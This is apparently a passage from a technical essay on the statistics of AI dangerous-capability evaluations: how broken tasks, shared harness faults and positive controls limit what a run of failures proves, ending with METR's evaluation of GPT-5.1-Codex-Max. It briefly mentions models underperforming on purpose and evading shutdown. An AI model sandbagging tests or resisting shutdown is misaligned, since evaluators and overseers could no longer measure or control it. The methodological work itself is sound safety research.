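*Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* makes the same adjustment for disease surveys. It includes the diagnostic test's sensitivity in the binomial formula to account for the chance that the test misses an infected person.

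### When the defect rate comes from an audit

The 30% in that calculation was known. In practice the evaluator has to estimate it, and an estimate from a small audit is very uncertain.

Suppose the 20 test tasks came from a large pool, and an auditor draws 10 other tasks at random from the same pool and finds three broken. The best estimate of the defect rate is still 30%, but the true rate could easily be 50%. One way to allow for this is to split the error allowance. The evaluator accepts a total error of 5% and spends half on the test results and half on the audit:

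1. Zero passes in 20 tasks, at 97.5% confidence, limit the observed pass rate to 1 − 0.025^(1/20) = 16.8%.
2. Three broken tasks in 10, at 97.5% confidence, limit the defect rate to 65.2% by the Clopper-Pearson method. At least 34.8% of the tasks therefore work.
3. Dividing the first limit by the second gives 16.8% / 0.348, or about 48%.

Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that either is wrong is at most 5%. The same 20 failures that first seemed to show a capability below 14% are now compatible with a model that can do nearly half of the tasks.

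In *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence*, DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues (2021) call this approach projection and describe it as simple but crude. They tried it on an early COVID-19 survey in Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of 3,300 people tested positive for antibodies. The test's error rates were estimated from two small samples of people whose infection status was known. In simulations of the survey, a standard 95% interval contained the true infection rate only 90.4% of the time. The projection interval practically always contained it but was about 46% longer. DiCiccio and colleagues also developed tighter methods, which are worth the extra computation when a projected bound falls just above the threshold.

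As audit size increases, the bound falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The table assumes that every audit finds 30% of its tasks broken and that the evaluator splits the error allowance evenly.

| Tasks audited | Broken | Highest plausible defect rate | Bound after 20 failures | Straight failures needed for a bound below 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 65% | 48% | 69 |
| 20 | 6 | 54% | 37% | 52 |
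| 50 | 15 | 45% | 30% | 43 |
| 100 | 30 | 40% | 28% | 40 |

When the audit is large, giving it less than half of the allowance tightens the bound. After an audit of 100 tasks, assigning 1% to the audit and 4% to the test results lowers the bound from 28% to about 26%. But no audit of the pool can lower it below 19.9%, the figure for a known defect rate of 30%. To get under 15%, the developer also needs more test tasks. Even if the defect rate were known to be exactly 30%, it would take 28 straight failures.

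It's usually better to audit the tasks the model took. If the auditor checks 10 of the 20 test tasks, chosen at random, and finds that seven work, the evaluator can ignore the 10 unchecked tasks and use the result of zero passes in seven. The bound is then 35%, lower than 48%, and the evaluator doesn't need to split the allowance. There is little reason to stop halfway through a test of only 20 tasks, since checking the other 10 would bring the bound back to 19.3% if three more turned out to be broken.

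### The Rogan-Gladen correction and when it misleads

Dividing by 0.7 works when defects cause only false negatives. The Rogan-Gladen correction covers both errors. It starts from the earlier equation for the observed pass rate, *q* = *s* *p* + *f* (1 − *p*), where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false pass rate and *p* the share of tasks the model can do. Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *q* = *f* + (*s* − *f*) *p*. Subtracting *f* and dividing by (*s* − *f*) then gives

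*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If a model scores 66% on a test with *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, the corrected score is 0.56 / 0.7 = 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for AI graders. The paper estimates *s* and *f* from answers whose correct grades are known, and its confidence interval includes the uncertainty in those estimates.

The correction is least useful for the results that inability claims most often rely on. If a model passes no tasks and *f* is zero, then *p* = 0/*s* = 0, whether 5% or 95% of the tasks are broken. The standard error is also zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual variance formula, and every term in it is zero when *q*, *f* and the corrected estimate are zero. A developer could therefore report a corrected capability of exactly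 0% with no uncertainty. To avoid this, evaluators should correct the upper bound on *q*, as in 13.9% / 0.7, rather than *q* itself.

If *f* is above zero, a low score can produce a negative capability estimate, which is impossible. With *s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1 and no passes, the corrected capability is −14%. Edwards and colleagues attribute such values to error rates that don't fit the results. Chance can also produce them in a small test. Rounding the estimate up to zero and reporting it as evidence of inability would hide the problem.

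The formula's estimate also becomes unstable as *s* and *f* get closer, because its variance grows with 1/(*s* − *f*)². When they are equal, the model's score carries no information about its ability.

Poorly measured error rates can be just as harmful. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, largely because the false positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. An upper bound from the corrected figures would be higher than the raw rate, even though the corrected estimate is less than half that rate.

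Using rates measured on another model is also risky. Fiedler simulated comparisons in which an AI grader had an *s* − *f* of 0.3 on one model's answers and a higher value on the other's. When the second value reached 0.6, a correction that used the same rates for both models was less accurate than no correction, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference less often. The same mistake is easy to make with a positive control. If the control passes 90% of the tasks partly because it has memorized the answers, its pass rate overstates *s* for the model under test, and the corrected bound is too low.

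In an inability claim, *f* is the most tempting parameter to misuse. Suppose a model passes five of 20 tasks, so *q* is 25%, and *s* is 0.7. If *f* is zero, the corrected capability is 36%. If the developer says that leaked answers and weak graders make *f* 0.2, the corrected capability falls to 10%, well below the threshold. Whenever *q* is lower than *s*, assuming a higher *f* lowers the capability estimate, so setting *f* to zero is the cautious choice.

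Meletis and colleagues report that disease surveys usually treat their false positive rate as zero because, when an infection is rare or absent, investigators follow up every positive until they confirm it or show it to be false. Evaluators can likewise read the run behind each pass and discard any false passes, which justifies setting *f* to zero, but they still have to correct for *s*.

### Counting every unchecked failure as a possible success

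All these calculations assume that the model would have done about as well on the broken tasks as on the working ones. A worst-case bound drops this assumption and treats every failure as a possible success unless someone has confirmed that the failure was real.

If a model passes *k* of the *n* tasks on a test and *u* of its failures are unchecked or spurious, its true score on that test is at most (*k* + *u*)/*n*. In the 20-task example, *k* is zero and *u* is six, so the true score could be as high as 30%. To extend this to other tasks of the same kind, the evaluator applies the Clopper-Pearson method to six passes in 20, which gives an upper bound of 51%.

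That is far above the 19.3% obtained by removing the six tasks. The gap shows how much the lower figure depends on assuming that those tasks were no easier for the model than the rest. In a 20-task test with a 15% threshold, even one doubtful task is too many under the worst-case method, because counting it as a success raises the bound to 21.6%.

A larger test allows more unchecked failures. In a 100-task test, the bound stays below 15% as long as passes and unchecked failures total no more than eight. A developer whose model passed three tasks could therefore leave five failures unchecked. If 30 were unchecked, the developer could start reading runs, and each failure they confirmed would lower the bound.

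Evaluators will often find this bound too pessimistic to use on its own, so it is most valuable as a check. If a claim holds under the bound, nobody needs to estimate a defect rate or argue about which tasks the model might have solved. If the claim holds only when the evaluator removes the broken tasks, it depends on a judgement about those tasks, and the safety case should explain that judgement.

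### Why repeated attempts don't repair a broken task

Evaluators often run a model several times on each task. Ten attempts at each of 20 tasks produce 200 results, and if all of them are failures, the formula for independent trials gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate. The evidence is weaker than this bound suggests, because the evaluator has tested only 20 tasks.

If six of the tasks are impossible, 60 of the 200 failures come from them, and a hundred more attempts at them would also fail. Removing those 60 leaves 140 failures on 14 tasks, which support the claim that the model can solve at most 19.3% of such tasks within ten attempts. This claim is stronger than one about a single attempt, but the bound is 19.3% for both because the number of working tasks is the same.

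Repetition helps with intermittent faults. If a server fails at random in 30% of attempts, the chance that it spoils ten attempts in a row is about six in a million. But a 30% failure rate can also come from faults that repetition doesn't overcome, so evaluators have to find out which kind they have.

Results can also be related without being identical, as when several tasks share a template. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes the standard adjustment. If each group has *m* results and the correlation within a group is ρ, the evaluator divides the number of results by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten attempts per task and a correlation of 0.1, 200 attempts count as about 105 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, as on an impossible task, they count as 20. The adjustment is approximate, but it helps prevent evaluators from counting the same evidence more than once.

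Reports don't always make the unit of a defect rate clear. The same paper discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The evaluators sampled five responses per prompt, so the card gives a rate per prompt but not the rate per response that a user would experience. To interpret an inability claim, readers similarly need to know how many different tasks the model passed, how many times it attempted each, and the rule for counting a task as passed.

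### When the hardest tasks are the broken ones

Removing broken tasks, or dividing the score by the share that work, gives a sound bound only if the remaining tasks are still representative. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, define a capability over a family of tasks and ask when a limited test can certify it. Random sampling lets an evaluator estimate average performance without knowing how the model works. Without random sampling, a model's errors could all lie in the untested part of the family. Similarly, a model's unseen abilities could lie in the tasks that didn't work.

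Hard tasks may well break more often, because they tend to need more servers, files and steps. Most of the tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were hard.

If the six broken tasks were the hardest, the 19.3% bound for the model that failed all 20 tasks still holds for the whole set and is, if anything, cautious. The other 14 tasks are then easier than average, and a model that fails those would probably do no better on the harder ones. The bound could be too low if the six broken tasks were the easiest, because the model might have been able to do all six had they worked.

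The problem is worse when the claim is only about the hard tasks, as it often is for a capable model. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 40 of them hard, and 25 of the 100 are broken. The model passes most of the easy tasks and fails all the hard ones, and the developer claims it can do fewer than 15% of hard tasks.

| | Defects spread evenly | All defects in the hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks that are broken | 10 | 25 |
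| Hard tasks that work | 30 | 15 |
| Upper bound for hard tasks after zero passes | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| Claim of "below 15%" | Stands | Falls |

The defect rate for the whole test is 25% in both columns, so the developer can't use it to judge whether the claim stands. It is an average, which can hide low sensitivity at the highest levels of danger. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models sensitivity as varying with the level of danger, and argues that sensitivity must be high at every level that matters if a test is to have a good chance of estimating the danger correctly.

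Evaluators should therefore estimate the defect rate separately for the tasks nearest the threshold. A random audit of 10 tasks from this 100-task test would include only about four hard ones. Auditing all 40 hard tasks would take four times as much work, but it would show how many of them worked, and the developer could then calculate the bound from those tasks alone.

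## How much confidence a record of failures can give

The upper bound of 13.9% from 20 straight failures means that a model with exactly that success rate would fail all 20 tasks 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the model's success rate is below 13.9%. Someone deciding whether to release the model needs to know the probability that it is above the threshold, given its results. That probability also depends on how likely the model seemed to be above the threshold before the test.

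### The likelihood ratio of an all-failure result

The likelihood ratio measures how much a result should change someone's opinion. For a test that a model fails completely,

likelihood ratio = P(all tasks fail, if the model is capable) / P(all tasks fail, if it is incapable).

By Bayes' rule, the odds after a test that the model is capable equal the odds before it multiplied by a ratio, which is the probability of the observed failures if the model is capable divided by their probability if it is not. A ratio of 1 means that the failures are no evidence either way, and a ratio near zero means that they are strong evidence of inability.

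Suppose that a capable model can do 15% of the tasks and an incapable one can do none. If all 20 tasks work and the model fails every one, the ratio is 0.85²⁰ / 1, or 0.039. From even odds, the probability that the model is capable falls to 3.7%. A developer testing a small model might start with a probability of 10% and should end at 0.4%. Another, testing the successor to a model that barely missed the threshold, might start at 80% and should end at 13%. Both would report the same upper bound. People will often disagree about the starting odds, so reporting the ratio in a safety case helps by letting readers update from their own.

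### One fault that makes every task fail

The harness is the software that passes a model's commands to the test environment and its answers to the grader. If a wrong network setting in the harness blocks every connection, a hacking test records only failures, however skilled the model is.

Let *c* be the probability of such a shared fault, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of tasks that a capable and an incapable model would pass without it. Then, for *n* tasks,

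likelihood ratio = [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)ⁿ] / [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

The numerator of this fraction is at least *c* and the denominator is at most 1, so the ratio is at least *c*. If there is a 5% chance of a shared fault, the ratio is at least 0.05 however many tasks the model fails. Starting from even odds, the probability that the model is capable is then at least 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

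Independent defects do not limit confidence in this way. If each task has a separate 30% chance of being impossible, the capable model passes 10.5% of the tasks on average, and its chance of failing all of them shrinks towards zero as tasks are added. The table gives the probability that the model is capable after it fails every task, starting from even odds and assuming that an incapable model never passes.

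| Tasks failed | All tasks work | 30% of tasks broken independently | 5% chance that one fault breaks every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.7% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| 50 | 0.03% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| 100 | Below 0.001% | 0.002% | 4.8% |

In the 20-task test, the independent defects leave slightly more doubt than the shared fault. At 50 tasks, the shared fault leaves about 12 times as much doubt as the independent defects, even though it is probably absent. An evaluator with a large test should therefore worry more about faults that all the tasks share than about an occasional server failure.

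The 5% is only an illustration, but faults in shared software are not rare. Buchanan and colleagues excluded roughly 27% of their runs because of infrastructure failures such as crashes and authentication errors. Those failures left an error message, so the team could filter them out. A fault that looks like an ordinary wrong answer is more dangerous for an inability claim. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grading failure that inflated every agent's score on one agent benchmark by between 24 and 34 percentage points. A similar fault that lowered scores would make every model look less capable.

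Some shared faults affect only part of the test. If a fault breaks 80 of 100 tasks, the other 20 still provide evidence, so the ratio can fall below *c*, but no faster than it would in a 20-task test.

### When more failures make inability less likely

The figures in the table rest on the assumption that an incapable model passes no tasks, but a model below the threshold can often do a few. If it can do 2% of them, further failures eventually raise the probability that the model is capable. With a 5% chance of a shared fault and even starting odds, that probability is 11% after 20 failures with no passes, 9% after 30, 22% after 100 and 43% after 200. It rises because even an incapable model should pass about four tasks in 200, so no passes at all suggests that the test isn't working.

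One genuine pass makes the failures much stronger evidence of inability, because it proves that no fault was blocking every task. If the model passes one task in 100, the probability that it is capable drops below 0.001%. Evaluators can therefore include some easy tasks that use the same servers, tools and grader as the hard ones. A pass on an easy task rules out only faults that would have affected that task, so passing one that never uses the network doesn't show that the network works.

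*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same reversal in police line-ups. Witnesses make mistakes, so perfect agreement points to a problem with the line-up. In the paper's model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but a badly run line-up leads 90% of witnesses to the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are badly run and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is badly run, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

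Software engineers face a similar problem when a program passes many tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that an assessor who suspects the results are correlated may gain no confidence from further clean tests, however many there are. A related paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), concludes that the assessor needs another kind of evidence to rule out the pessimistic explanations for a clean record. An inability claim therefore needs evidence that the test can record a success.

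A small chance of a fundamental error can also account for most of the risk in other kinds of risk estimate. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that the probability a risk assessment gives for a disaster holds only if the assessment's main argument is correct. Suppose a safety report puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 10% chance that the report is wrong and the true risk is one in a million. The overall risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

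### The evidential ceiling and what a clean result is worth

Barnett and Thiergart hold that failures cannot set an upper bound on capability. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur accepts many criticisms of safety tests but rejects the conclusion that they are nearly worthless. On Kaur's view, we can calculate how much a clean result can prove.

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. Most of the examples concern harmful outputs, so a clean result is one with no harmful output, just as an all-failure result has no passes. If an unsafe model produces harm at rate *u* and an acceptable one at a lower rate *v*, a clean result on *n* independent prompts has a likelihood ratio of

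[(1 − *u*) / (1 − *v*)]ⁿ.

On 520 prompts, the size of one popular benchmark, a clean result is 0.07 times as likely from an unsafe model that does harm on 1% of prompts as from a safe one that does harm on 0.5%. It therefore lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. Clean results are strong evidence of safety only when an unsafe model would do harm often. Even 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe if an unsafe model's rate is below about one in 70,000 and a safe model's rate is half that.

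Capability tests are often at the favourable end of this range. If a capable model would pass 60% of the tasks, five straight failures have a ratio of 0.4⁵, or about 0.01. This is a good reason to reject the claim that failures are worthless as evidence, provided the tasks work and the inability claim is limited to the prompts and tools that the evaluators used. Kaur, like Barnett and Thiergart, concludes that a run of failures shows almost nothing about the broader claim that no method could bring out the capability. Barnett and Thiergart worry most about this limitation for a misaligned system acting alone, which might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

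In one of Kaur's comparisons, with an unsafe rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one harmful output. This is less striking than it sounds, because both results favour the acceptable model. An unsafe model would produce about five harmful outputs on average, and an acceptable one between two and three. A single harmful output both counts against the model and carries less evidence than a clean result only when the unsafe rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

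The formula also applies to other test procedures if *u* is the chance that the procedure reports the problem in an unsafe model and *v* is the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. If *u* is 90% and *v* is 10%, a single negative result divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If both are 90%, a negative result provides no evidence. Defective tasks lower a capable model's chance of passing, which brings it closer to an incapable model's chance, so each failure is weaker evidence of inability.

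The ceiling assumes roughly independent trials, and a shared fault can lower it drastically. Suppose an unacceptable model produces harmful outputs on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. A clean result on 100,000 prompts then carries 72 bits of evidence, enough to divide the odds that the model is unacceptable by more than a billion trillion. A 5% chance that the grader misses every harmful output limits that factor to at most 20. In this example the evidence almost disappears, because even the acceptable model should produce about 50 harmful outputs, so a count of zero would mainly be evidence of a broken grader.

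### Positive controls in drug trials and AI tests

A positive control addresses shared faults directly. Drug regulators have long experience with them, because they also judge studies that find nothing. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram, and this can fatally disturb the heart's rhythm. *FDA's insights* (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration evaluates the risk. In a thorough QT study, the upper confidence bound on the average lengthening must be below 10 milliseconds. The study must also include a drug that is known to lengthen the interval, usually moxifloxacin. If the study fails to detect that drug's effect, regulators can't use it to clear the new drug.

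In *Evaluation of the Effect of Momelotinib on Cardiac Repolarization*, the control, moxifloxacin, was part of the same experiment. All 48 volunteers received a placebo, moxifloxacin and two doses of the new drug at different times. The lower confidence limit for moxifloxacin's effect was above 5 milliseconds at two of the measurement times, which showed that the study could detect a small change.

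Regulators may waive the control if the study tests exposures at least twice the highest expected in patients, since a real effect should then be easier to see. An AI developer might similarly argue that a control is unnecessary because the model had twice as much time as any attacker would have. The case for a waiver is much weaker in AI testing, because extra time can make up for slow work but not for a server that is down.

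In an AI test, the control should use the same harness, servers and grader as the tested model, preferably on the same day, and the evaluator has to know from some other source what the control can do. If the control is known to be able to do all 20 tasks and passes 18, the best estimate of the test's sensitivity is 90%, and the lower 95% bound is 72%. The evaluator can use this lower bound to correct the upper bound on the tested model's capability. Even a single genuine pass shows that the test can record a success.

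Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the relevant capability in them. NIST, the US standards agency, reported something close to a control in its evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a simulated network that takes 32 steps to attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and an earlier Chinese model, GLM-5.2, reached step 11, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. The US models' results show that the network could be passed beyond steps 11 and 17, so an impassable step at either point does not explain the weaker models' averages. Kimi K3 also completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, so the whole route was passable at least once.

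A control can also be built into each test. *Doc2Harness* (2026) evaluates how well models write harnesses for coding agents, and some of its tests check that something does not happen. These tests could pass for the wrong reason, for example because a file that the agent must not read was never there. One test uses a link to an outside file, and its control opens the same link with a different tool to confirm that the file is readable. If a control fails, the benchmark discards any pass that depended on it. A hacking test could similarly include a script that confirms each target server is reachable just before the model starts.

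Controls need to match the claim. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a paper on modelling emotion in audio, ran its controls on each participant separately because its conclusions were about individuals. Likewise, if a developer claims that a model can't do the hardest hacking tasks, the control has to pass some of those tasks. The same paper made its measurements more sensitive to a known effect, and the effect under study still did not appear. An evaluator could similarly repair a test until the control's score rises, then check whether the tested model's score rises too. If it doesn't, the remaining failures are stronger evidence of inability.

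### A control model that does not resemble the tested model

One objection is that the control may pass and the tested model fail because the harness suits only the control. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compared combinations of models and harnesses on six benchmarks and found that the ranking of the harnesses depended on the model.

In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026), models doing security tasks had to write their actions in JSON, a structured text format. In pilot runs with a strict controller, interface failures dominated the results for several safety-trained configurations. The main experiments used a different controller but kept the same tasks and success criteria. A control model that handled the strict format well would have passed, making the test look sound.

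The objection limits what a control can show without making it useless. Suppose the 5% chance of a shared fault consists of a 4% chance of one that would stop any model and a 1% chance of one that would stop only the tested model. A passing control rules out the first kind and leaves about a 1% chance of the second. Starting from even odds, a record of failures can then lower the probability that the model is capable to about 1%, compared with 4.8% without the control. If the percentages are reversed, a passing control lowers that limit only to 3.9%.

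Evaluators can check both the tasks and the harness. If a capable control model passes the tasks, they are passable. To show that the harness works for the tested model, evaluators can have that model pass easy tasks or carry out a solution they supply. If it fails even when given the solution, they should suspect the harness before concluding that the model lacks hacking skill.

Even with both checks, a control could pass the hard tasks by a method the tested model would never use. Reading the failed runs is still the best protection against this.

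### Several evaluations that share a harness

A developer who cites three negative evaluations as independent confirmation overstates the evidence if they share a harness. Suppose each evaluation has many tasks and a 5% chance of a fault that makes every task fail. If the three use separate systems and their faults are independent, the chance that all three are faulty is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. If they use the same harness, one fault can invalidate all three, and the likelihood ratio stays at or above 0.05.

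Most real cases fall between these extremes. If one percentage point of each evaluation's 5% comes from a component that all three use, such as a program that starts the test servers, the limit is about 1%, 80 times as high as for fully independent evaluations. Adding a fourth evaluation that uses the same component would hardly lower the limit.

Evaluations may have related faults even if they share no code. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, cite a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently by different people still failed in correlated ways. They also compared several ways of checking software written by an AI agent. An AI verifier that started afresh found more of the 46 planted faults than the builder's own tests did. Using a verifier from a different company didn't improve detection further. These results come from ordinary software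 rather than capability tests, but they suggest that changing the supplier does not guarantee independent errors.

Smaller dependencies matter within a single evaluation. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), tasks in the same application share menus and navigation, so an agent's results on them are correlated. Confidence intervals that treat such tasks as independent are far too narrow. The adjustment for groups of correlated results gives a rough number of effective trials, but the exact binomial method requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur therefore recommends a beta-binomial model, which represents the correlation directly.

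Neither method will detect a fault that affects every task, because there is no unaffected group to compare with. If all 200 results are failures, evaluators can't tell from the results alone whether the failures were independent or one fault caused them all. To find out, they have to inspect the harness, run a control or repeat part of the test on a separate system.

### A model in which tests give only a lower bound

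In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova and colleagues treat failures more cautiously. They place danger on a single scale and estimate a model's danger as the highest level at which any test detects it. This estimate is a lower bound, because the model may have more dangerous abilities that the tests missed. If no test detects danger, the bound is zero.

Each level of danger has a detection rate, which is higher where the tests are more sensitive. To find the chance of missing a model that has crossed the threshold, one adds up the detection rates over all levels between the threshold and the model's true level. If the total is *R*, then

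chance of missing the crossing = e^(−*R*).

In one of the paper's simulations, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With fairly insensitive tests, the chance of missing a model at level 10 is just under 10%. If testing becomes much weaker above level 6, the chance rises to 40%. With tests four times as sensitive up to level 6, the chance is only about 10% even with that weakening. If the threshold is above the point where testing weakens, both sets of tests fail to detect that a model has crossed it more than 80% of the time.

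Bova and colleagues leave for later work the problem of estimating what a model cannot do, but their formula helps with it. The formula gives the chance that every test misses a dangerous model, which is the numerator of the likelihood ratio for an all-failure result. Failures don't raise the lower bound, but judged by this ratio, they can still make a high level of danger less probable.

The model assumes that the tests give no false positives and share no faults. False positives could push the estimate above the true level, so it would no longer be a lower bound. Shared faults would make a missed crossing more likely. If *R* is 10, the formula gives a chance of missing the crossing of about one in 22,000, but a 5% chance that the whole set of tests is broken raises this to about one in 20.

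### Stating confidence and listing defeaters

A safety case has to combine confidence in the tests with confidence in the rest of the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried this on the inability template by Goemans and colleagues in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases that includes a systematic search for defeaters, or reasons the argument could fail.

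Overall confidence in an argument can be calculated in two ways. One multiplies the probabilities that its parts are true, which requires them to be independent. The other adds up the doubts about each part, which gives a cautious figure even if they are not independent. For a small fragment of a safety argument with seven parts, both methods required about 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. The fragment was about detecting new kinds of attack after release, but the arithmetic is the same for test results. A 5% chance of a shared fault would use up nearly all the doubt allowed for the whole fragment.

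Barrett and colleagues suggest that some claims follow directly from their evidence and can have a probability of 1. Their example is the claim that a system did not score above the apprentice baseline, supported by a second review of the result. That is reasonable for a claim about the recorded score, but doubt about whether the score reflects the system's ability then has to appear elsewhere in the argument, or the calculation will omit it. Their checklist of defeaters covers whether evaluators have compared their methods with independent baselines, but not whether the tasks can be passed.

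An inability argument needs at least these four defeaters on its list:

| Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| One fault made every task fail | A capable control passes in the same setup |
| The harness doesn't work for the tested model | The tested model passes easy tasks with the same tools |
| Some tasks are impossible | Reference solutions, or people given only the instructions, pass them |
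| The grader rejects valid work | Reviewers find no correct solutions among the failed runs |

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) suggests including confidence in the test process and its grader as probabilities in the calculation. It also describes gaining confidence by weakening the claim. For example, an engineer who is 90% sure that a system meets a demanding safety standard may be 99% sure that it meets a weaker one. This helps when the uncertainty comes from a small sample. Twenty failures give much more confidence that a model can do fewer than half of the tasks than that it can do fewer than 15%. But weakening the claim does not remove the doubt about whether a fault blocked every attempt, because such a fault would stop a more capable model as well as a less capable one.

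Developers can at least state such doubts next to the claim. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) claims that Claude Opus 4 has weak deception capabilities on complex tasks, but adds that the company is not highly confident in its methods for bringing those capabilities out. Such a caveat would be easier to use if it included a number. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for biological and chemical evaluations, includes sample wording in which a developer states in advance that a score below 60% would be "strong evidence" against a capability. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a capable model would score below 60%, which a positive control can help estimate.

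Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a defeater should raise confidence or merely restore it to its earlier level. Judging by the likelihood ratio, the answer probably depends on whether the earlier confidence level already accounted for the doubt. If a developer had allowed for a 5% chance of a shared fault, a successful control should raise confidence above its earlier level. If the developer had assumed that the harness worked, the control only justifies the confidence already claimed.

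## How task defects should widen a safety margin

A safety margin is how far below a capability threshold a model must score before the developer treats it as below the threshold. If the threshold is 50% on some test, the developer might require a score under 30%. The 20-point gap has to cover everything that could make the model more capable than its score indicates, now or before the next test.

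### The parts of a margin

Part of the margin covers sampling error, which comes from chance in which tasks were included in the test. It can raise or lower a score, and it shrinks as the test grows. Task defects that make capable models fail always lower the score, and adding more tasks of the same quality doesn't reduce their effect, though an audit can measure it.

Scores can also be too low because evaluators used weak prompts or tools, allowed too little time, or tested a model that underperformed on purpose. These effects are harder to quantify than a defect rate. The UK's AI Security Institute describes drawing out a model's full ability as part science and part craft, with methods that often transfer poorly between models or tasks.

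The last part of the margin covers growth in capability before the next test. This growth is a real change in the models, so this part would be needed even if the test were perfect.

Developers should calculate the allowances for sampling error and for task defects separately, partly to avoid counting a defect twice. If an auditor has found and removed the broken tasks, those tasks no longer lower the score. Removing them makes the test smaller, so the allowance for sampling error has to grow, but the allowance for defects only has to cover those the audit may have missed.

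### When to multiply and when to add

The earlier upper bounds divide a score by the share of tasks that work, so the number of points added grows with the score. If 10% of tasks are unsolvable, a model that can do 20% of the working tasks scores 18%, and one that can do 80% scores 72%. A developer who measured the two-point loss on the weaker model and added two points to the stronger model's score would undercorrect by six points.

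A worst-case margin should add the share of doubtful failures to the model's score. If a test has 200 tasks and six of the model's failures are doubtful, correcting them could raise the score by at most three percentage points, whatever it was. A model that scored 5% could therefore have scored up to 8%. Dividing 5% by 0.97 instead would add less than a fifth of a point, but that is suitable only if the broken tasks resemble the others, and the model might have been able to do all six.

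No correction is needed if the threshold comes from people whom the same defects held back as much as the model.

For example, a developer might have a 200-task test with a threshold of 50% and believe that 15% of the tasks are unsolvable.

| Step | Highest acceptable level |
|---|---|
| Threshold | 50% |
| Subtract 10 points for growth before the next test | 40% |
| Subtract 5 points for better prompts and tools | 35% |
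| Multiply by 0.85 for unsolvable tasks | 29.8% |
| Subtract 5.3 points for sampling error | 24.4% |

The developer first subtracts allowances for growth and better tools from the threshold, because both change what the model can do. The developer then adjusts for task defects and luck, which affect how that ability translates into a score. Without the adjustment for unsolvable tasks, the limit would be about 29.5%, and the developer would clear a model that scored 27%.

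### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, that is detailed enough to show how correcting for task defects changes an actual safety margin. METR wanted to know whether, within six months, OpenAI's models could become dangerous by speeding up AI research more than tenfold or by acquiring the resources to keep running while evading shutdown. It therefore needed an upper bound on the capabilities of future models as well as an estimate for the current one.

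Its main measure was the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. METR gave the model 170 tasks, mostly in software, and fitted a curve to its successes and failures. METR set out the formula in a March 2026 post on the uncertainties in the method, and it can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

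where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes) and an 80% time horizon of only about 30 minutes. Its two horizons imply a logistic curve with a slope (β) of about 0.82. A model can still succeed at tasks longer than its time horizon, and this curve predicts success on 29% of eight-hour tasks and 16% of 20-hour tasks.

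METR then read many of the failed runs from an earlier version of the model. Some failures were spurious because the instructions were ambiguous or the task assumed tools or access that the agent didn't have. When METR excluded seven problematic tasks, the model's estimated time horizon rose about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's rose by the same proportion. The defects had made both models look less capable without changing how they compared.

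#### Why seven tasks moved the estimate by 28%

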